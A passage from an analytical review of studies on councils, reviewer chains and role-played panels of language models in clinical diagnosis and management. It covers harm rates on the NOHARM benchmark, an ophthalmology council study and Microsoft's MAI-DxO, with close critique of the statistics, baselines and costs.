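| Omission only | 60.4% | 44.5% | 9.7 | 13.8 |
| Commission only | 18.8% | 22.6% | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Both | 20.8% | 32.9% | 3.3 | 10.2 |
| All harm | 100% | 100% | 16.0 | 30.9 |

By this count, about 29 of the councils' 300 answers (10%) had omission-only harm, compared with 165 of the members' 1,200 (14%). The councils left out necessary steps less often than their average member did. Omissions made up a larger share of the councils' harmful answers because harmful recommendations fell even more. If answers with both types of harm count towards each, harmful omissions fell by about 46% and harmful recommendations by about 63%.

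The proposed explanation is that a council keeps steps that several members support and drops those that only one suggests. A chair reducing four five-step plans to one may well do this. But if this were the main effect, the councils' plans should have been less complete than the average member's, and they were more complete. The explanation fits the comparison with the OpenAI models better, since each of them wrote more complete plans than its council. The study doesn't report the type of harm for each member, so readers can't directly check whether the fast council's eight losses to GPT-5.2 were omissions.

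The evidence on severity is weaker. Six of the councils' 300 answers were severely harmful (2.0%), compared with 56 of the members' 1,200 (4.7%). Among harmful answers alone, the severe share was 12.5% for the councils and 15.1% for the members, and the councils' odds of a more severe rating were 0.62 times the members', with an interval from 0.36 to 1.08. Because that interval includes 1, the discussion section's statement that the remaining harm shifted toward lower severity is stronger than the evidence supports. Six severe answers are also too few to compare the three councils with one another.

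### Why a strong member can beat its council

Misaghi and colleagues offer two explanations for the OpenAI models' results. One is a ceiling effect, since a model that makes few mistakes leaves little for the others to correct. The other is dilution, in which weaker members' answers make a strong answer worse.

A ceiling can explain why a council fails to improve on its best member, but not why it does worse. GPT-5.2 was safe on 91 cases, and the fast council gave harmful answers on eight of those. Explaining that requires something like dilution, where the chair might replace a good step with a more popular but worse one, or merge two plans that don't fit together. In the giant cell arteritis case, one member might recommend a same-day eye examination while the other three suggest an eye appointment within a week. If the chair settles on "prompt ophthalmology review", it loses the same-day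 examination needed to protect the patient's sight.

*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss on 100 research questions, six of them medical. The council's members were newer models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5). Another model, Grok 4.6, organized their answers into notes in one call and wrote the final answer from those notes in a second. When exactly one member had met a requirement of the scoring guide, the council's answer met it only 51.1% of the time. Merging the answers in a single call did worse, at 43.7%. If a medical chair loses useful steps at a similar rate, a member that often has the only complete plan will do better alone.

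In that study, the council scored 70.98 out of 100, about 5 points above its average member. Its lead over its best member, Claude Opus 5, was only 0.47 points, with an interval from −0.69 to 1.61.

Misaghi and colleagues suggest that deliberation in the eye councils corrects errors with diminishing returns, so weaker models gain more. The flagship council did gain least over its average member. But the fast council gained more accuracy than the open-source council, which contradicts the researchers' statement that the open-source models gained most. They also note that the flagship and fast models came from American companies and the open-source models from Chinese ones. Since ophthalmologists in North America, Britain and Ireland wrote the reference answers, some of the open-source models' lower marks for management may reflect different medical customs.

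The paper's practical advice is to consider councils mainly for fast and open-source models, which hospitals are more likely to use at scale because of cost or rules about where patient data can go. This advice is hard to defend for the fast models. A hospital that can use all four of them can also use GPT-5.2, which was safer than the fast council whichever judge was used and needed one call instead of nine. The advice makes more sense for open-source models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. But the open-source council's advantage over its best member depended on the judge, so a hospital would need to test the council on its own cases first.

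### Limits of the study and newer models

Besides the limits of the vignettes and the grading, Misaghi and colleagues note that the results might depend on the number of members, the choice of chair and the form of discussion. Each chair was also a member, so the answers being compared are not fully independent, but the researchers argue that their statistical method is still valid.

Another limit is that developers have since released successors to most of the models. GPT-5.2 is 35th and Gemini 3 Pro is 59th of the 248 models ranked on Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page, which uses a combined index of many benchmarks. In October 2026 alone, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) recorded the arrival of Claude Haiku 5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all successors to members of the three councils.

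As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. In *AI Consilium*, the closest medical work, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 190 difficult published cases. Each panel used a single model in up to five clinical roles, rather than a mix of models. The model wrote a separate opinion in each role, then reviewed and revised a joint report for up to five rounds. A judge model calibrated against physicians' ratings scored the reports.

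Averaged across the models, the joint reports scored higher than the main specialist's first opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. The gains were largest in setting priorities, sticking to the facts of the case and reasoning coherently. But a joint report took many more model calls than a single opinion. Bokov and colleagues warn that earlier medical studies of this kind do not show that interaction between agents causes the gains, because extra sampling and computation can also improve answers.

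Other recent work is less closely related. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) tested open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on four-option exam questions, and left proprietary models and open-ended cases to future research.

Newer, stronger models should make fewer mistakes for a council to correct, which would shrink its gains, but a stronger chair might increase them by keeping more of the best member's plan. A repeat of the experiment would need new vignettes, since the old ones are public. It could also show much more by comparing the council with a vote, the top-ranked member's unedited plan, and the chair's own revision of its first answer.

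## Reviewer chains and mixed teams on real specialist consultations

Wu and colleagues used NOHARM's specialist consultations to test single systems, reviewer chains and other teams of models. They published the first results in December 2025 and had revised them heavily by July 2026. The two versions differ on when a team helps.

### Single systems and the option of doing nothing

The July version reports how often a system's plan contains at least one error that could cause severe harm. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reproduces the rates for 20 general models and four clinical retrieval tools. The table shows some of these rates, along with a control that only reassures the patient.

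| System | Type | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA | Retrieval tool | 2.9% |
| Doximity Ask | Retrieval tool | 4.8% |
| OpenEvidence | Retrieval tool | 5.1% |
| Glass Health | Retrieval tool | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | General model | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General model | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | General model | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 15.6% |
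| Grok 4.3 | General model | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | General model | 24.6% |
| Reassurance only | Control | 37% |

Small differences in this table could be due to chance. With the equivalent of 116 to 183 independent cases, the margin of error for GPT-5.5 is about 4 to 5 percentage points either way. AMBOSS ranked first in an independent safety benchmark, as it advertises, but its lead over the other three retrieval tools is not statistically significant. Newer models are not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, had a lower rate than its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

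Every system did better than doing nothing. Wu and colleagues argue from this result that anyone worried about harm from AI should also count the harm of leaving things as they are, especially where specialists are scarce. But doing nothing is an easy standard to beat, since the researchers chose clinically important cases, where reassurance was bound to do badly. It is also unrealistic, because a doctor without AI would seldom do nothing. The control is more useful as a baseline for judging how large the other rates are.

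Omissions caused about 77% of the severe errors in the December version and still cause most of them in the July version. They make up a larger share of severe errors among weaker models. A severe omission is possible in 37 of every 100 cases. If omissions account for three-quarters of GPT-5.5's severely harmful plans, it left out something critical in about 7 of those 37 cases, or roughly one in five. On the same assumption, Llama 4 Maverick did so in about half. A reviewer that only looks for dangerous advice would therefore miss most severe errors.

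Wu and colleagues describe these percentages as indicators for a selected set of cases, not as rates of events in real care, so none of them measures how often patients are injured.

#### Whether retrieval tools are really safer

Other evidence on retrieval tools is less favourable. Researchers at NYU Langone compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The three general models did better on 100 questions from physicians, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. Graders assessed the answers for correctness, completeness, avoidance of harm and clarity. In NOHARM, by contrast, OpenEvidence had about a third of Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of potential severe harm.

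The two tests measure different things, so both results could be right. A tool that finds the relevant guideline may list the critical steps well, which counts heavily toward its NOHARM score, but answer an ordinary question less clearly or completely. Retrieval doesn't prevent serious mistakes. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes misread research and a dangerously high drug dose in answers from OpenEvidence.

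In November 2026, Medscape announced that its Clarus model had scored 88.6% on NOHARM v2 and that the best published competitor had scored 86.2%. The announcement doesn't give a rate of severe harm, so the table above can't include these scores.

The retrieval tools raise the standard for councils. A council of general models might beat all its members on NOHARM and still be less safe than one retrieval tool that a hospital can already buy.

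### The first account of teams

In the December 2025 version, all the teams were reviewer chains of two or three models. One model, the Advisor, answered the case, and one or two others, the Guardians, then reviewed and revised the answer, with instructions to reduce harm. The main measure was Safety, the early score that added up weighted errors in each case.

Wu and colleagues reported that the odds of ranking in the top quarter for Safety were 5.9 times as high for a team as for a single model. Among the five best systems of each size, three-model teams scored 8.0 points higher on Safety than single models (95% interval 4.0 to 12.1) and 4.9 points higher than two-model teams. An 8.0-point difference in score does not mean that 8% fewer patients would be at risk.

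#### What 5.9 times the odds means

The ratio sounds as if most teams were very safe, but the published totals suggest otherwise. The analysis covered 177 systems. If 31 were single models, 146 were teams, and the top quarter held about 44 systems. Two single models and 42 teams would fit the reported ratio:

$$\frac{42/104}{2/29} \approx 5.9.$$

On these reconstructed counts, about 29% of the teams were in the top quarter, compared with 6% of the single models, but most teams were still outside it.

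The comparison also does not separate the effect of teamwork from the quality of the models. Wu and colleagues could not test every combination, so they built teams from a subset of the models. The models tested alone included old, small ones such as o1 mini, which had the lowest Safety score. If the teams used better models on average, they would have had higher odds of a good score even without any changes by the Guardians.

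#### Why picking the top five favours teams

Selection is a separate weakness of the 8-point gain, because the best five of a large group will usually score higher than the best five of a small group, even when the groups are equally good on average.

Suppose the Safety scores of single models and of teams are both normally distributed, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 6. The top five of 31 single models would then average about 69, and the top five of 100 teams would average about 72. The teams would appear to lead by 3 points even though teamwork had no effect. The number of teams and the standard deviation are invented, but a standard deviation of 6 is realistic because the single models' real scores ran from 46.1 to 69.5.

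Selection may therefore account for a large part of the 8 points, though probably not all of it. If the scores vary because some teams really are better, trying a hundred of them produces a better system, but part of the improvement comes from the search. If the variation is luck, the advantage will shrink on new cases. Wu and colleagues picked the top teams and measured their lead on the same 100 cases, so their result can't distinguish real differences between teams from luck.

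#### Diversity and the order of the models

In the first version, mixed teams also appeared to do better. Each three-model team's diversity score was the average of the number of different models and the number of different companies represented. Scores ranged from 1 for three copies of one model to 3 for three models from three companies. Each extra point of diversity was associated with about 5 more points of Safety and smaller gains in Completeness and Restraint.

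This pattern fits the idea that different models catch different mistakes, but a team of three different models is also more likely to include a strong one. In the best team in this version, Llama 4 Scout, the weakest member, wrote the first draft, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and then LiSA revised. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest Safety score of any single model, and LiSA had the highest Completeness score.

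A chain of cautious reviewers can also cut too much from a plan. Across the 177 systems, Safety was highest at middling levels of Restraint, which measures how well a system avoids doubtful recommendations. Systems that recommended very freely or very little scored lower on Safety. A Guardian told only to remove harm might remove something essential, such as the high-dose steroids for the woman with giant cell arteritis, because of their side effects.

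### What the later version found

By July 2026, Wu and colleagues had changed the scoring rules and the grader, so changes in results between the versions are weak evidence of progress. The clearest example is the reassurance control, whose severe-harm rate rose from about 29% to 37% though its advice was the same. Llama 4 Maverick fell from among the five safest systems, with a severe-harm rate not significantly different from the best, to last of the 24 systems charted.

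The team experiments changed too. The researchers now compared three arrangements:

- **Self-review:** a model revises its own answer.
- **Serial chain:** a different model revises the answer.
- **Parallel ensemble:** several models answer separately, and one combines their answers. This is a council with a chair but without the peer reviews.

In all three, later models could read everything the earlier ones had received and written. The researchers compared each team with its best member, which is a much harder test than the earlier comparison with single models in general.

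By that standard, teams did not always help. Wu and colleagues warn that combining models without considering their order or relative strength can make the result worse. The choice of the last model mattered most, and in a 2026 version of the paper, the three highest-scoring teams all ended with GPT-5.5.

A strong final reviewer can restore a step that a weaker earlier reviewer deleted, but its own deletions are permanent because no one reviews after it. The same applies to the chair of a parallel team, so choosing the strongest model as chair is a better rule than choosing the one most popular with users, as Misaghi and colleagues did.

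#### How much another model's draft is worth

The most informative comparison is between teams with the same final reviewer and the same number of models, where the reviewer works on either another model's answer or its own. Reviewing another model's answer raised the severity-weighted F1 by 2.6 points on average. This comparison tests whether seeing other models' work is better than looking at the case again, which the ophthalmology study did not test.

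The gain is real but modest. In the sample answer for giant cell arteritis, adding the missing eye examination raised F1 by about 11 points. A team that made one correction of that size in about one in four cases, and changed nothing else, would gain 2.6 points on average.

Even this comparison doesn't show that a team beats its best member. Llama 4 Maverick will probably produce a better plan by reviewing GPT-5.5's draft than by reviewing its own, because GPT-5.5's draft is better to begin with. But GPT-5.5's plan might have been better still without the review. A builder who has GPT-5.5 should make it the final reviewer, then check whether it produces better plans when it reviews other models' drafts than when it reviews its own.

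#### Giving the single model the same instructions

Improvements caused by the wording of a reviewer's prompt can also be mistaken for benefits of teamwork. In a study led by Mount Sinai, brief safety reminders alone cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models, and helped 19 of them (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*). The study tested responses to prepared clinical instructions, so the effect may differ in size for full management plans.

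The Guardians in the first version of NOHARM had explicit instructions to avoid harm, which may explain some of their apparent benefit. Such instructions can also backfire, as one did for GPT-5 in Wu and colleagues' prompt tests. A fair control is therefore a single model that has the same instructions and reviews its own answer as many times as the chain does.

### Testing a council on these cases

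A builder can submit a council to NOHARM as if it were a single model. ARISE Network asks for one web address that accepts a case and returns a free-text plan within 300 seconds. It must stay available for at least 72 hours and handle five to ten requests at once. A council of four would make 20 to 40 simultaneous model calls in its first stage, so the builder should check the providers' limits in advance.

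A full run costs about $125 to $400 for a large single model. It would cost roughly $2,000 to $7,000 for a nine-call council that costs 18 times as much per case, as in the earlier example. The builder should also test the final reviewer or chair on its own, once answering alone and once reviewing its own answer with the same prompt. Without these runs, the builder will learn the council's rank but not whether the other members contributed to it.

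The split between public and private cases also helps with the selection problem. A builder can try many teams on the public cases, choose one, and submit only that team for the full test. Its score on the private cases won't be inflated by the luck that helped it do well on the public ones, as long as the builder doesn't keep submitting new teams until one does well.

### When a doctor is the final reviewer

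In most hospitals, a council's answer would go to a doctor, who would decide what to do. The doctor would then be the last reviewer in the chain, and could discard a good step just as a weak model can.

The December 2025 version compared models with ten internists who worked without AI on 30 of the cases. The best model scored 9.7 points higher than the internists on Safety, while the weakest models scored well below them. The comparison was small and didn't test doctors and models working together, and the 9.7-point gap is again for the best of many models.

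For the July version, Wu and colleagues ran a randomized crossover study with 101 physicians, in which every physician worked under all the conditions. This prevents one condition from looking better just because it had better doctors. Most of the physicians worked in internal medicine, family medicine or emergency medicine. Each of them wrote plans for six cases:

- two with conventional resources, such as internet searches and medical reference works, but no AI;
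- two with a chat window connected to GPT-5.4;
- two with any resource, including the chat and commercial tools such as OpenEvidence.

The order of the conditions varied, and the grader used for the models also scored the 606 plans.

AI help significantly improved the physicians' plans. But many physicians hardly used it, and those who declined it missed much of the benefit. Among the 220 responses in which a physician wrote to the assistant, the median number of messages was one. Sending more messages was not associated with higher scores (rank correlation −0.07), though physicians may have asked more questions about harder cases.

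The evidence that AI helps is strongest when the researchers compare the conditions as assigned. When they compare plans by whether the physician used AI, the comparison is no longer randomized, and physicians who chose to use it may differ from those who didn't.

#### What the physicians left out

Physicians with AI help still scored below many systems working alone. They often left out appropriate steps that the AI had recommended. Some of this gap may come from how briefly physicians write. A physician who writes "start steroids, urgent eye review" may take for granted several routine steps that a model would list.

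Wu and colleagues also calculated that the physicians' plans would have scored significantly higher than the GPT-5.4 assistant used in the study if they had included all the AI's recommendations. This suggests that the physicians knew useful things the assistant had missed, and that the problem lay in combining their knowledge with the AI's.

One limit of the study is that its physicians were volunteers, recruited partly through social media, and nearly half already used AI often or daily. Learning from the AI in one case may also have affected how they handled later cases without it. The cases were specialist questions given to generalists, so AI may help less with problems they handle every day.

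#### What this means for a council

None of the study's three conditions was designed to test a council, so the study can't show whether doctors would use a council's answer better than a single model's. It does show that an improvement in the written plan can be lost before it reaches the patient. If a council's only advantage over its best member is a few added steps, and doctors adopt half of them, about half of the advantage is lost, but the hospital still pays for every model call.

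The way the chair presents its answer may therefore matter as much as what it adds. A chair could list the steps most dangerous to omit first, each with a short reason, and keep optional tests separate. For the woman with giant cell arteritis, the list would start with steroids and an eye doctor's visit, both today, because she could go blind. The software could also ask the doctor to accept or decline each urgent step, so that nobody drops one by accident. Wu and colleagues did not test these designs, so they may not work.

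A direct test would randomly assign doctors to receive either the council's plan or its best member's plan, in the same format and at about the same length, and then grade the plans the doctors write. If the doctors' plans are equally safe in both groups, a hospital has no safety reason to pay for the council, even if the council's own plan scored higher.

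## A panel that asks questions and orders tests

In the ophthalmology study and NOHARM, a council receives all the findings at once, whereas a doctor has to collect them. Sequential diagnosis also tests how well findings are collected. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, must request any other information, and decides when there is enough to name the disease.

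Microsoft built a council for this task, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which is a role-played panel of five physicians. The company's researchers released a preprint about it in 2025 and published a newer, peer-reviewed study in *Science* on 22 October 2026.

### Turning a journal case into an encounter

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the benchmark, SDBench, in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They reduced each of 304 consecutive clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published between 2017 and 2025, to a short abstract. The only information in one abstract is that a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and that antimicrobial drugs have not helped.

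From there, the system can ask questions about the history and examination, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which it can do only once. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full article and answers requests. It gives the result of a scan only if the system orders that scan. It doesn't interpret results, and it refuses vague requests. For the woman with giant cell arteritis, it would answer a question about pain on chewing but refuse an order for "blood work", because the system has to name each test.

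Many requests are for information the article doesn't contain. At first the gatekeeper replied "Not Available", but this revealed what the real doctors had not investigated. The researchers therefore had it invent a plausible result that fit the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, flagged eight as possible problems, and decided after discussion that none had revealed the diagnosis.

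Each encounter also has a price. A visit costs $300 however many questions it includes, and it ends when the system orders a test. The software matches each test order to a billing code and looks up the 2023 price at a large US health system. The totals are rough, but the same prices apply to everyone.

In the preprint, OpenAI's o3 graded the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A 5 means the diagnosis was identical or more specific, and a 4 means it missed a minor detail that would hardly change treatment; both count as correct. A 3 means the general category was right but an error would alter the tests or the outlook, so "vasculitis" would probably be marked wrong if the published diagnosis were giant cell arteritis.

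Physicians at Microsoft checked the judge's grades on 112 diagnoses, half from the panel and half from human doctors. They disagreed with five grades and thought four of those were too strict. Kappa between the physicians and the judge was 0.70 for the panel's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. This is much better agreement than the two judge models in the ophthalmology study reached on harm, although a diagnosis is easier to grade than a plan.

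### One round of the panel

The five roles have names that describe their duties:

- **Dr. Hypothesis** keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- **Dr. Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests that best separate those diagnoses.
- **Dr. Challenger** looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it.
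- **Dr. Stewardship** suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information, and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
- **Dr. Checklist** makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

A case in the *Science* paper illustrates what the researchers hope to gain by dividing the work this way. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, describes a patient who had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve damage, ordered a series of tests, and concluded that several causes contributed. The panel, which also ran on GPT-5, connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's gastric bypass surgery and low fruit intake. It proposed scurvy, a severe lack of vitamin C, and ordered a blood test that confirmed it.

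Here is how the decisive round could have gone, with invented details. Dr. Hypothesis ranks nerve damage from a lack of vitamin B12 first, scurvy second and a bleeding disorder third. Dr. Test-Chooser proposes a plasma vitamin C level and a nerve conduction study. Dr. Challenger objects that nerve damage would explain the falls but not the gums. Dr. Stewardship postpones the nerve study, since the vitamin C test is cheaper and may settle the question. Dr. Checklist confirms that "plasma vitamin C" is a test the gatekeeper will recognize. The panel then has to agree on its next action, and here it orders the vitamin C test.

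When the result arrives, Dr. Hypothesis should update the list by Bayes' rule. Suppose scurvy had a probability of 0.25 before the test, and a very low vitamin C level occurs in 95% of such patients with scurvy and 10% of those without it. The new probability is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.95}{0.25 \times 0.95 + 0.75 \times 0.10} \approx 0.76.$$

A test that was equally likely to be abnormal with or without scurvy would leave the probability at 0.25, so there would be no reason to pay for it. But the role is only a prompt to a language model, whose probabilities may not follow the rule closely.

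#### A published transcript

The preprint includes a transcript of a real run, on a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. After 15 questions, the panel ranked IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, first. Below it were Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disease in which abnormal immune cells build up in the tissues, and lymphoma. The panel ordered a cheap blood test for IgG4. The level was normal, so it moved IgG4-related disease to third and put Erdheim-Chester disease first. It then ordered a biopsy, a genetic test on the tissue and X-rays of the leg bones. In each of these rounds, the roles' published contributions are only a sentence or two each, all in one message, so the exchange is much more compressed than a discussion among separate members.

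The transcript also marks which results the gatekeeper invented, including the IgG4 level, the biopsy and the X-rays. The panel had written that a particular staining pattern would prove Erdheim-Chester disease, and the invented biopsy showed exactly that pattern. Because the gatekeeper has the diagnosis, it can invent a result that fits, whereas a real biopsy may be inconclusive. This doesn't obviously favour the panel over a single model, since both use the same gatekeeper, but it may make all the accuracy scores higher than they would be in a hospital.

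### What the panel adds to its model

In the *Science* study, the GPT-5 panel got 83.2% of the journal cases right, while generalist physicians who could use reference works and the internet got 36.1%, according to Antipov (2026), in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*. But GPT-5 without the panel got 78.9%. The model alone accounts for about 43 points of the panel's 47-point lead over the physicians, and the five roles add about four. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, also objects that most of the gain comes from the underlying models.

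The table shows results for both generations of the system on the 304 journal cases. The o3 figures come from the preprint and the GPT-5 figures from the later study, so comparisons within each model are more reliable than comparisons between the two models.

| Arrangement | Right diagnosis | Estimated cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
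| o3 panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 panel, no budget | 83.2% | $5,431 |
| GPT-5 panel, with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| GPT-5 panel, with a tighter budget | 79.6% | $1,303 |

#### Accuracy

With GPT-5, the panel got about 253 cases right and the model alone got about 240. Whether chance could explain the 13-case gain depends on how many cases only the panel got right (rescues) and how many only the model alone got right (losses). With 24 rescues and 11 losses, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time if the panel made no difference. With 30 and 17, the figure would be about 8%. For o3, the gain was about ten cases, which Nori and colleagues report was not statistically significant.

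The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, with weaker models gaining more. The gains were significant for every model in that comparison except o3 and o4-mini. The researchers suggest that weaker models benefit from having to keep a list of hypotheses and choose tests systematically, while stronger models already do some of this by themselves. Similarly, among the eye councils, those made up of flagship models gained least over their average member. A current leading model may therefore gain less than the 11-point average.

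No pair in the table has exactly equal costs. The closest pair is o3 alone and several o3 panels combined. The combined panels got about 21 more cases right for slightly less money, a significant gain. However, each panel worked through the case independently and a further panel chose the final diagnosis, so the gain includes any benefit from repeated sampling. A fair control would run o3 alone several times and choose among its diagnoses in the same way. The preprint doesn't report one, so the extra accuracy could come from the roles, the repetition or both.

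The two cases that the researchers describe in detail can't settle this either. One is the scurvy case. In the other, from the preprint, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. O3 alone suspected a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and a recording of brain activity, and gave the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of care. The o3 panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and got the right answer for $795. Such cases make the mechanism believable, but a reader also needs to see the cases where the single model was right and the panel's discussion led it to reject the right answer.

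#### Cost

The savings are larger and clearer than the gains in accuracy. With the tighter budget, the GPT-5 panel was as accurate as GPT-5 alone at about 15% of the cost. In the budgeted versions, a separate model call estimates the price of the tests, and the panel can cancel them before the order goes through.

A panel that orders tests can save money by avoiding unnecessary ones, contrary to the usual argument that councils are expensive. Nori and colleagues estimate that the model calls cost about 15 cents per case, so avoiding one unnecessary scan saves far more than the extra calls cost. A council that only answers written vignettes can't save money this way because it orders no tests.

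But the savings may not require a panel. In the preprint, the prompt for the single model called for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis and didn't mention cost. The panel had one role devoted to cost and a limit of three tests per turn. When the researchers made the o3 panel request one item at a time on 56 cases, its accuracy stayed at 83.9% and its average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991. Some of the cost gap between the panel and the single model may therefore also come from the ordering rules. A builder could test this by giving the single model the same limit, the same budget tracker and an instruction to spend carefully.

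The pricing also strongly favors asking questions. In the transcript of the 63-year-old woman, all 15 questions fall within one $300 visit. One question was about recent imaging, and the answer described two CT scans and an MRI. A system that ordered those scans again would have been charged for all three. A good doctor would also look for old reports before repeating a scan, so asking first is a useful skill, but this benchmark may overstate how much it saves in a clinic where patients forget their results and each question takes time.

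The system is not always cheaper than doctors. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) describes it as selecting tests with lower estimated costs, which is true of the versions with a budget. Without a budget, the GPT-5 panel spent $5,431 per case, more than the $4,725 spent by physicians with references.

### Why the doctors' score rose from 20% to 36%

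The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports Microsoft's 2025 claim that MAI-DxO was four times better than experienced doctors, based on a top score of about 85% against 20%. By October 2026, the ratio had fallen to "more than twice" in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The panel's accuracy had hardly changed, and the ratio fell mainly because of a change in what the doctors could use.

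For the preprint, the researchers recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists. The physicians used the same text interface on the 56 most recent cases. The researchers barred them from using search engines, language models or other online sources, because a search could lead straight to the journal's article with the answer and some search engines display AI summaries. This protected the test but made the physicians' work unrealistic. The physicians averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%.

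In the *Science* study, generalists scored 22.3% without references, close to the old figure, and 36.1% with them. If the groups were otherwise similar, access to references added about 14 points, which explains nearly all of the change in the baseline. The higher figure is the better comparison for a working doctor, although it could be too high if any of the physicians found the original articles.

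Other features of the 2025 comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. The researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they averaged 36 each at about 12 minutes per case. A small group of physicians can also give an unstable baseline. In *AgentClinic*, another benchmark in which a model must question a simulated patient, three physicians averaged 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points.

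The newer study also used a second set of 325 emergency department patients. Antipov reports that the panel got 80.3% right and the physicians 46.8%. This is useful evidence that the system's lead doesn't depend on journal puzzles, but it doesn't show how much the panel's roles added to the model's own ability. Measuring that would require a score for GPT-5 alone on the same patients. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, a single older model with no panel already did better than two physicians on most of its emergency comparisons.

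In the preprint, the o3 panel did slightly better on the 56 most recent cases than on the full set, which makes memorization less of a concern there. The developers held back these cases until they had finished designing the system, and the journal published most of them after the models' training data ended.

The *Science* paper's 15 authors all work for Microsoft and own its shares, and by late October 2026 no independent group had replicated the results. A replication would be most useful if it also tested the single model with the panel's rules and budget, because the existing results don't show how the two would compare under those conditions.

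### What a right diagnosis leaves out

In SDBench, the system can ask questions, order tests or make a diagnosis, but it can't treat the patient, and the encounter ends with the diagnosis. A panel that waited for a biopsy before diagnosing giant cell arteritis would get full marks for accuracy, however long the patient went without steroids. The benchmark therefore can't measure the harm from a management plan or detect the omissions that cause most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

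Dr. Stewardship considers mainly the price of a test, which is a poor measure of its risks and delays. A biopsy can cause bleeding, and a cheap blood test can take days to come back. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would have to consider invasiveness, discomfort, delays and whether a test is available.

Grading only the final diagnosis can also hide weak reasoning earlier in the case. Researchers at Mass General Brigham gave 21 models 29 published cases in stages, and medical students graded each stage. The models were good at the final diagnosis, but each failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate differential diagnosis. MAI-DxO keeps a list of three diagnoses throughout, so its researchers could grade that list after each round. This would show whether the panel considers dangerous diseases early or only once the test results are decisive.

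As in most vignette sets, everyone in the journal cases is ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the panel would diagnose disease in a healthy person. A related objection is that the cases are unusual. The Stack summed this up as "Finding zebras, not recognising horses?", after the medical saying that hoofbeats usually mean horses.

The benchmark also simplifies the information by presenting findings as text, so the system never has to interpret an image or examine a patient. The gatekeeper answers in clinical language, while users in the study by Bean and colleagues often left out facts a model needed.

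The physicians in both studies were generalists working alone. In practice, a generalist with a case this difficult would ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a hospital team. Neither study tested specialists, so the results can't show whether the panel would do better than the doctors who normally solve these cases.

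### The planned hospital study

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will receive their usual care and also interact with the system, and specialists will compare its conclusions with doctors' independent decisions. According to 字母榜, the researchers want to know whether it can help with triage, or deciding who needs care first.

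Yesil also names the Mayo Clinic as a trial site, but Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes that collaboration as developing a separate healthcare model. This model would build on the work on MAI-DxO and run first within Mayo's systems.

Such a study is feasible. In October 2026, the Boston hospital reported on a trial in which 98 patients described their symptoms to Google's AMIE by text before attending a clinic appointment. A doctor supervised each conversation as it happened.

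The Microsoft study will test how well the system judges urgency, which SDBench doesn't score and which a system can get wrong even when it names the right disease. It will also include patients who give incomplete answers and some who turn out not to be seriously ill. Because the patients receive their usual care, the study can show how closely the system agrees with doctors but not whether patients do better when doctors follow its advice. Testing GPT-5 alone on the same patients would be harder than testing it on a benchmark, because the model would need to ask its own questions. The researchers could randomly assign patients to talk to either the panel or the single model, with the same instructions, and compare how many urgent cases each one misses.

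## How deliberation goes wrong and how to notice it

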